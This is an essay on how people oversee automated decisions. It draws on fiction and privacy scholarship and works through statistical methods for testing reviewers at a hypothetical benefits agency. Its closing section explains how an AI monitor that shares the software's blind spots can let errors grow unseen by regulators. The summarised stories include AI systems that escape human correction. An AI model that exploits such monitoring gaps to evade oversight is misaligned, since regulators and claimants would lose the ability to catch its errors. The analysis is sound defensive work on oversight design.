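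In Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report", two reports predict a murder, but for different reasons and in incompatible futures. Precrime's computers count them as a majority because the name and the crime match. AI models that check another model can produce the same kind of false agreement.

The outside check works in a narrow sense, because the Army receives the predictions and finds a real flaw in them. But the Army had lost much of its power to Precrime and wants it back, as The World Dick Made's *The Minority Report* explains. Kaplan plans to use the minority report to discredit Precrime and carry out a coup. Anderton then kills him to protect Precrime, which also makes the majority's prediction come true. Neither man is trying to find out whether the people in Precrime's detention camps were guilty. The critic Hazel Pierce, quoted on Philip K. Dick Fans, reads the story more as an attack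 on the authorities' misuse of information than as a defence of human rights.

Nobody could easily find out which of the people arrested would have killed. If Precrime arrests 1,000 people and none of them kills anyone, the result looks the same whether all 1,000 predictions were right or half were wrong. SuperSummary's *The Minority Report* notes that the future can't be completely fixed, because then no arrest could prevent a murder. But if it isn't fixed, some of the people arrested might have changed their minds. Anderton believes that only the head of Precrime could change his mind, because nobody else sees the prediction in time. That suggests showing people the prediction and seeing what they do, a much milder policy than arrest.

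### An AI judge that listens

In the film *Mercy*, released in January 2026, a defendant talks with the AI system that is judging him. Chris Raven, a Los Angeles detective, wakes up strapped to a chair, accused of murdering his wife. The AI judge, Maddox, is part of a court that Raven helped to promote. There are no lawyers, jury or appeals, according to Loud and Clear Reviews' *Mercy (2026) Movie Review*. Maddox puts the probability of Raven's guilt at 97%. Grow Omaha reports that he has 90 minutes to get it below 92%, or the court will execute him.

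If the court's percentages are accurate, 8 of every 100 people executed at exactly 92% are innocent, as are 3 of every 100 at 97%. The threshold is therefore a written limit on how many innocent people the court may kill, although it sounds like a strict test of guilt.

The only safeguard is Raven's chance to change the estimate, and it works. According to *Mercy (2026 film)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, police arrest his partner on the force and his Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor, Maddox shuts off, and the case against him is dismissed. But Raven investigates murders for a living. Maddox has access to police files, cameras, social media and phone data, as Common Sense Media's *Parents' Guide to Mercy* describes, and Raven knows what to look for in that material. A bus driver given the same 90 minutes would have a much worse chance.

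Unlike the older machines, Maddox responds to arguments and can revise its judgment. This makes it a better judge than Dickson's computers, but it is also the only reviewer of its own decisions, so Raven would have nobody else to ask if new evidence did not change its judgment.

The critics were mostly unimpressed. Bahr, reviewing the film for the Associated Press, disliked the countdown clock that stays on screen for most of it. Grow Omaha complains that the filmmakers never explain how Los Angeles got rid of due process, so the film doesn't show how such a court could come to exist or who could close it. Looper's *Mercy Review* calls the film's treatment of AI's dangers superficial and quotes Raven's solemn remark that humans and AI both make mistakes. That is true, but the remark omits that they differ in how easily someone else can correct them.

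### What the overseers know, want and can stop

| Work | Overseer | Knowledge | Motive | Power to stop the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | Committee of the Mending Apparatus | Complaints, and one part of the Machine | To keep people calm | None, because it depends on the Machine |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | World Co-ordinator | The errors, but not their cause | To protect humanity | None, because the Machines control the economy |
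| "Computers Don't Argue" | Clerks, courts and a governor | Mostly the latest record, though the governor knows the truth | To process the case, or in the governor's case to save the man | The governor can pardon, but the system has to deliver the pardon |
| "The Minority Report" | Precrime's head and the Army | The predictions, but not whether they would have come true | To keep or regain power | Either could bring Precrime down |
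| *Mercy* | The accused | Nearly all the evidence | To survive | Only in his own case, by persuading the judge |

In these works, knowing that a system has failed is not enough to save anyone. Kuno knows that the Machine is stopping and Dickson's governor knows that the prisoner is innocent, but neither can act on it in time. Anderton is the only overseer who clearly has both the knowledge and the power to end a system, and he commits murder to keep it running. Dick pays the most attention to overseers' motives. Asimov's and Dickson's overseers mean well, but their task is too hard.

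In all the works except Dick's, anyone seeking a remedy has to go through the machine. Vashti complains through it, Byerley asks it for an explanation, the governor's pardon needs its routing system, and Raven appeals to the judge that is about to execute him. The Army in "The Minority Report" has its own copy of the predictions and can publish its findings without Precrime's help. It has better access than any other overseer in these works, and the story would probably end well if oversight were its only aim.

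### Kafka in privacy law

In 2001, the American law professor Daniel Solove used Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* as a metaphor for what large databases do to people. In the novel, two officials tell Josef K. that he is under arrest, but they don't know why. A secret court has a file on him, and he learns almost nothing about it. Solove thought Kafka's court was closer to the problem than the more usual comparison, George Orwell's Big Brother, who watches everyone, because the court harms K. through indifference and error and gives him no meaningful part in the process.

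The novel people have in mind affects which remedy seems natural. Someone afraid of Big Brother in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* will want to keep information secret, while someone in K.'s position in *The Trial* needs to see the file and answer it. Most privacy laws try to help people in K.'s position by giving them rights over their data.

In *Kafka in the Age of AI*, Solove and Hartzog (2024) argue that these rights address a real problem in the wrong way. They point out that Kafka's characters tend to cooperate with whoever is harming them. In *The Trial*, K. accepts the court's authority even though it holds its hearings in shabby living rooms, and he submits to his own execution. In "Before the Law", a parable within the novel, a man wants to pass through a gate, but a doorkeeper advises him not to. Nobody stops him, yet he waits for permission until he dies. In "In the Penal Colony", an officer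 is so proud of his execution machine that he climbs into it, and it malfunctions and kills him.

Solove and Hartzog conclude that people given control over their data will often give it up, so the law should restrict what organisations can do. In *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI*, a Tech Policy Press interview about their article, Hartzog argues for duties on companies and basic protections for everyone. Solove and Hartzog also criticise the GDPR for relying on a right to human involvement in automated decisions, since that involvement often won't improve them. They cite Green's survey and the work of Crootof and colleagues for this claim, rather than Kafka.

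Lawyers have used Kafka to challenge theories of human behaviour since at least 1985. That year, Robin West used Kafka's characters to dispute the work of Richard Posner, a legal scholar who held that people agree to things because they want to be better off. West replied that people often simply obey.

Kafka's novel supports reading K. either as a man who needs more rights or as a man who would never have used them, so readers can't use it to decide which remedy is better.

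### Whether stories count as evidence

These works cannot show how often real reviewers fail, because writers choose how their stories end. A story in which a clerk catches the mistake early would be dull, so writers have good reason to make safeguards fail. Real scandals are also a biased sample, but they involve failures that actually happened.

A story can also give readers the wrong idea of the technology, as Solove points out about "The Minority Report" on his blog, TeachPrivacy. A precog supposedly sees the future, whereas an AI prediction assumes that past patterns will continue. Someone checking a benefits agency's fraud scores would do better to ask whether they rest on records from a time when claimants lived differently than to ask whether fate can be changed, which is the question precogs raise.

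Solove and Hartzog concede that Kafka exaggerates human nature for comic effect, but they support his portrait with research. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people readily obeyed an authority, and a study by Yafit Lev-Aretz and Aileen Nielsen, which found that people often blame themselves when someone uses their data in unexpected ways. This is a fair reply, but the support for their conclusion comes from the research. Kafka supplies only a hypothesis, and *The Trial* would be no reason to doubt the studies if they had found the opposite.

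Fiction is better at refuting claims about what *must* be true, because a single coherent counterexample is enough. Dickson's story describes officials who mostly follow the rules and condemn an innocent man. Even though it never happened, it refutes the claim that the result is bound to be right if every official follows the rules. Only real cases can refute the weaker claim that following the rules *usually* leads to the right result.

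Stories can also suggest tests. The invented benefits agency could send an obviously absurd refusal through its own appeals process and see whether anyone opens the claimant's original letter. It could also have a manager order the software stopped on a holiday weekend and time how long that takes.

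## How review of cases can inform regulators

The hypothetical benefits agency's reviewers check 100,000 decisions a year, so their findings could help a regulator notice if the software gets worse. The easiest statistic to collect is the override rate, the share of automated decisions that reviewers change, but it is nearly useless by itself.

### Why the override rate is ambiguous

Suppose reviewers change 1,000 of 100,000 decisions a year, an override rate of 1%, and never change a correct one. If the software made 1,000 errors, the reviewers caught them all. If it made 10,000, they missed 9,000, and that many claimants were left with a wrong decision. The override rate is the same in both cases.

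In terms of the error share e, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f, the override rate is

eh + (1 − e)f

Even if f is zero, the agency knows only the product of e and h, not either figure separately.

The override rate can also stay steady while the system gets worse. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, the override rate is 1%. If the error rate rises to 10% while reviewers become complacent and catch only a tenth of the errors, the override rate is still 1%.

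Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that an outside audit found officers following VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases, and asks whether they were using their own judgement. The question is fair, but officers who judged every case correctly would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was wrong in 5% of cases.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wanted organisations to identify reviewers who both routinely agreed with a system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO also expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. This log is useful, but it contains only the errors that reviewers caught.

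### Planting known errors

The agency can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by adding to their queue 200 files that it knows the software got wrong. If reviewers overturn 20 of these, they catch 10% of errors. If they also overturn 1% of ordinary files, the estimated share of ordinary files with errors is 1% ÷ 10% = 10%.

With only 200 files, the true hit rate, and therefore the error share, could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 15%. That range is wide, but it rules out software that is wrong only 1% of the time.

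The calculation assumes that all 1,000 overrides were correct. Experienced officials can test this by rechecking a sample of the overrides. If half were mistakes, the reviewers made 500 real corrections, and the estimated error share falls to 0.5% ÷ 10% = 5%.

The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers catch 10% of real errors but 40% of planted ones, the agency will estimate an error share of 2.5% when the true share is 10%. Errors found on appeal are poor test material because someone has already noticed them.

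Airports use a similar method, Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals and then tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends it mainly to keep people alert when real threats are rare. At the agency, only about one file in 500 would be a test, so reviewers would work in more normal conditions than people in most experiments. The method is still unproven in benefits offices, and the ICO lists "mystery shopping" with misleading information only as an option to consider.

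A false refusal planted to test reviewers could leave a real claimant without rent money, so the agency should never attach a false result to a live claim. It can use closed files with the identifying details changed, and have someone outside the review team make sure no letter or payment goes out. Closed files may still describe people's illnesses and family problems, so the agency needs a legal basis for reusing them. The best reviewers will try to phone the claimant, so the agency also needs someone to answer those calls.

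Reviewers should know that the agency uses test files, but not which ones they are. The results shouldn't affect anyone's pay, because each of the 25 reviewers would see only 8 test files a year. A reviewer who catches 10% of errors has a 43% chance of missing all 8, and a colleague who is no better may catch two by luck.

### Deciding a sample of cases again

Planted errors test reviewers only on faults that somebody thought of. To find other faults, the agency can draw a random sample of claims and have experienced officials decide each one from the beginning, without seeing the software's output or the reviewer's conclusion.

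Suppose regulators decide 1,000 claims again and find that the software was wrong in 100, of which the reviewers had corrected 10. This directly measures the software's error share (10%) and the reviewers' hit rate (also 10%). The 100 errors are also good material for future test files.

The officials will make mistakes too. If the software is wrong on 5% of claims and the officials are wrong on 3%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 77 of the 1,000 claims, and the software will be right on about 28 of those. A third person should therefore settle the disagreements.

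The officials also need to check facts outside the file. If the software treats two adults at one address as a couple, it may take a phone call to learn that they are flatmates. Without such calls, this method would miss concept drift, a change in how the recorded data relates to people's actual circumstances.

The agency could ask the officials reviewing cases whether the lawful result also serves the purpose of the benefit. An official who has to refuse an applicant because her document arrived ten days late while she was in hospital would probably answer no. If that answer became more common, it could show that the system was drifting from the benefit's purpose even though every decision was legally correct.

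The American food assistance programme has rechecked decisions on a large scale for many years, though not blindly. States re-examine a random sample of cases every month, and federal officials recheck some of those. The US Department of Agriculture publishes the error rates and can penalise states whose rates stay too high. In 2015, its inspector general found that states had been using the process to reduce the errors they reported, and the department published no national rate for that year or the next. The people who recheck decisions should therefore not work for the agency that made them.

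Other authorities have no regular check. In 2025, the Dutch data protection regulator was concerned that the Belastingdienst, the tax authority at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal, still didn't periodically investigate whether its selection tools could discriminate.

Sampling can't replace the review of individual cases. As the EDPS points out, it usually finds errors after they have done harm, and people outside the sample may get no correction. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the ICO doesn't accept ad hoc spot checks as sufficient human involvement. But deciding cases afresh may help these officials stay competent to oversee AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep this competence by practising the work that AI now does for them.

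### Two reviewers for the same file

The EDPS describes two ways to have a second person check a decision. In sequential review, the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's conclusion. In parallel review, neither reviewer knows what the other decided, so neither can influence the other.

Parallel review also lets the agency estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose two reviewers check the same 2,000 files. Anna finds 60 errors and Ben finds 50, including 30 that Anna also found. Anna caught 30 of Ben's 50, which suggests that she catches about 60% of all errors. If her 60 errors are 60% of the total, there are about 100. Together they found 80, so they probably missed about 20. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

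The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If Anna and Ben both wrongly think that a back payment counts as wages, neither will report the cases where the system makes that mistake, and the estimate will leave them out. Pairing reviewers with different training might help.

### Appeals and repeated faults

Appeals already produce second decisions, so analysing them by group takes little extra work. Suppose 40 members of the agency's small group appeal and 20 succeed, while 2,000 other claimants appeal and 400 succeed. The small group's success rate of 50%, compared with 20% for the other claimants, is a good reason to investigate that group's refusals.

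The number of successful appeals can mislead if some groups rarely appeal. The agency should give the regulator the number of refusals, appeals and successful appeals for each group. A group with few appeals but a high success rate may have many wrongly refused members who never appealed.

Reviewers and tribunals could also have a duty to report patterns to the regulator. This might cover any cause that accounts for ten reversals within three months, or any ruling that a method is unlawful. Suppose 25 reviewers correct 100 refusals a year in which the software mistook a back payment for wages. Each reviewer would see only about four of these cases a year, but a shared log would record ten in about five weeks.

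Under this duty, the Ombudsman would have received the tribunal's unpublished ruling against income averaging before he reported on Robodebt. The argument for such a duty, and for breaking down appeals by group, rests on past failures like this one rather than on trials of either measure.

| Design | Yearly work at the agency | Drift it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 200 files (10 working days), plus preparation | More errors hidden by less careful review | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
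| Fresh decisions | 1,000 files (50 days), plus about 4 days for disagreements | Changes in the cases or in what the data mean; rules that defeat the benefit's purpose | Changes in small groups, unless the sample includes extra files from them |
| Parallel second review | 2,000 files (100 days) | A rise in errors that at least some reviewers recognise | Errors that both reviewers overlook |
| Appeals by group | A few days of analysis | Wrongful refusals concentrated in one group | Overpayments, and groups that hardly ever appeal |
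| Duty to report patterns | A few minutes per report, plus the regulator's time | Repeated faults with one cause; new uses of a score, if claimants mention them | Faults that nobody recognises |

### Green's test before launch

Green's proposal for evidence and approval before launch has two stages. In the first, the agency must show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software is. Green mentions facial recognition and predictive policing, which many critics consider violations of basic rights.

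For other uses, the role of software depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests, software can mostly decide alone, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people decide by default and use the algorithm only if experiments show that it helps them. The invented agency might let software compare income with the limit but leave claims of hardship to caseworkers.

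The agency must then test people and software together. Green suggests starting with a quick, cheap laboratory experiment on members of the public, then testing the staff who will do the job. The agency may go ahead only if the tests suggest that decisions will improve and that staff can provide the planned oversight. It also needs a plan for monitoring afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

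These tests would give a regulator a benchmark for measuring later reviews. If caseworkers caught 60% of planted errors before launch but catch only 30% of similar ones two years later, their review has become worse. By contrast, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier expect the AI Act's duty concerning awareness of automation bias to be difficult to enforce. A regulator can't see whether someone is aware of a bias.

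In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and decides whether the agency may use the algorithm. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and has to justify the final version in light of public comments.

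The full proposal was untested when Green published it. None of the 41 policies in Green's survey required an agency to test how people worked with an algorithm before launching it, or to get public approval. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for compulsory tests while the EU was debating the Act, but the final articles on human oversight don't include them. A British bill would have required public bodies to publish a risk assessment before using an automated decision system. It passed the House of Lords in February 2025 but, according to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), had not reached the Commons by January 2026 and was unlikely to progress without government support.

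### Laux's institutionalised distrust

The legal scholar Johann Laux starts from an idea in democratic theory: people have better reason to trust institutions that don't assume anyone is honest or competent. Elections and courts exist partly because officials may be neither. The EDPS lists the six principles that Laux derives from this for human oversight. At the benefits agency, they might work like this:

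- *Justification*: The agency explains in a detailed report why it needs the software and what it expects from it.
- *Periodic mandates*: The people who audit the reviewers change every few years, before they become too close to the agency.
- *Collective decisions*: Several people, not one, decide whether an error rate is acceptable.
- *Limited competence*: The office that plants test files has no power over the software or the reviewers' careers.
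- *Accountability in court*: Claimants can sue if the oversight fails.
- *Transparency*: The agency publishes the reviewers' test results and discloses any use of AI in overseeing the software.

Some of these principles conflict. When an auditor leaves after three years, the successor needs time to rebuild the knowledge that is lost. The EDPS also cites research suggesting that institutionalised distrust might not work if an organisation's own norms are biased. If everyone at the agency thinks that people with irregular incomes are probably cheating, replacing one auditor with another from the same office won't change much.

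### Delay, cost and political capture

Testing and approval take time, and claimants could be worse off while they wait. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, its clerks get 8% wrong, and new software would get 5% wrong. A six-month delay then causes 1,500 extra errors. But if the software instead gets 10% wrong and the agency uses it for three years, it causes 6,000 more errors than the clerks would have. If the tests reliably stop bad software, the delay prevents more errors than it causes as long as more than one system in five is that bad. Agencies can shorten the delay by testing software on old files while the public reviews the plan. Green would require the full procedure only for high-stakes uses.

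Planted errors, fresh decisions and parallel reviews would together take the invented agency about 164 working days a year, less than one of its 25 reviewers works. These checks would be harder for a small town, because a smaller caseload doesn't reduce the necessary sample by much. With 2,000 claims a year, the town would have to decide about 670 again to match the precision of the agency's sample of 1,000. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens believes that many small municipalities' audit offices lack the means to investigate algorithms. Towns that use the same software could share a sample, although they would then learn less about their own reviewers.

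Political capture is the hardest of these problems. A council that wants to save money may approve software despite poor test results, and a majority may tolerate errors that fall on a small group. Companies can also gain influence. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the AI Act's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments could shift regulatory power to private actors. Publishing the evidence makes a bad approval more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it. The small group affected by the errors also needs rights it can enforce in court, whatever the council decides.

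Green also worries that effective human oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose. An agency with a 95% hit rate would have a good answer to complaints about errors, and might use that answer to deflect complaints about a surveillance program that shouldn't exist. That is a good reason to decide whether a use is acceptable before measuring how well people oversee it.

### Using AI to monitor decisions

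An AI monitor could check all 100,000 decisions instead of a sample. It could compare each payslip with the income figure the software used, look for similar claims with different results, and sort thousands of appeal letters by the fault they describe. Checking every decision would be particularly useful for small groups, which a random sample barely covers.

Suppose the software makes 5,000 errors and 95,000 correct decisions, and the monitor flags 80% of the errors and 2% of the correct decisions. It would flag 4,000 errors and 1,900 correct decisions. Checking these 5,900 files would take about 295 working days, or one and a half reviewers' time, so a monitor would reduce human work but not eliminate it.

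The monitor may make the same mistakes as the software. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 errors come from documents that both misread. The monitor flags 80% of the other 2,000, or 1,600. If the agency believes that the monitor catches 80% of all errors, it will estimate that the software made only 2,000. If these shared errors then double to 6,000, the monitor will still flag 1,600, and the regulator will see no drift.

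Buying the monitor from another supplier may not solve this, because different companies can train their models on similar data. Giving the monitor evidence that the software never used, such as employers' payroll records, would probably help more. The agency should also test the monitor with errors that people found in random samples, not with errors generated by another AI model.

The ChatGPT-5.1 trial offers some evidence that AI can help people check AI, but it tested advice on individual cases, not whether a monitor could detect drift.

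An agency can check whether the monitor and the software share blind spots by having people re-decide 1,000 files that the monitor did not flag. In the example, they would find about 11 errors if the monitor really caught 80% of all errors, but about 35 if it misread files in the same way as the software.
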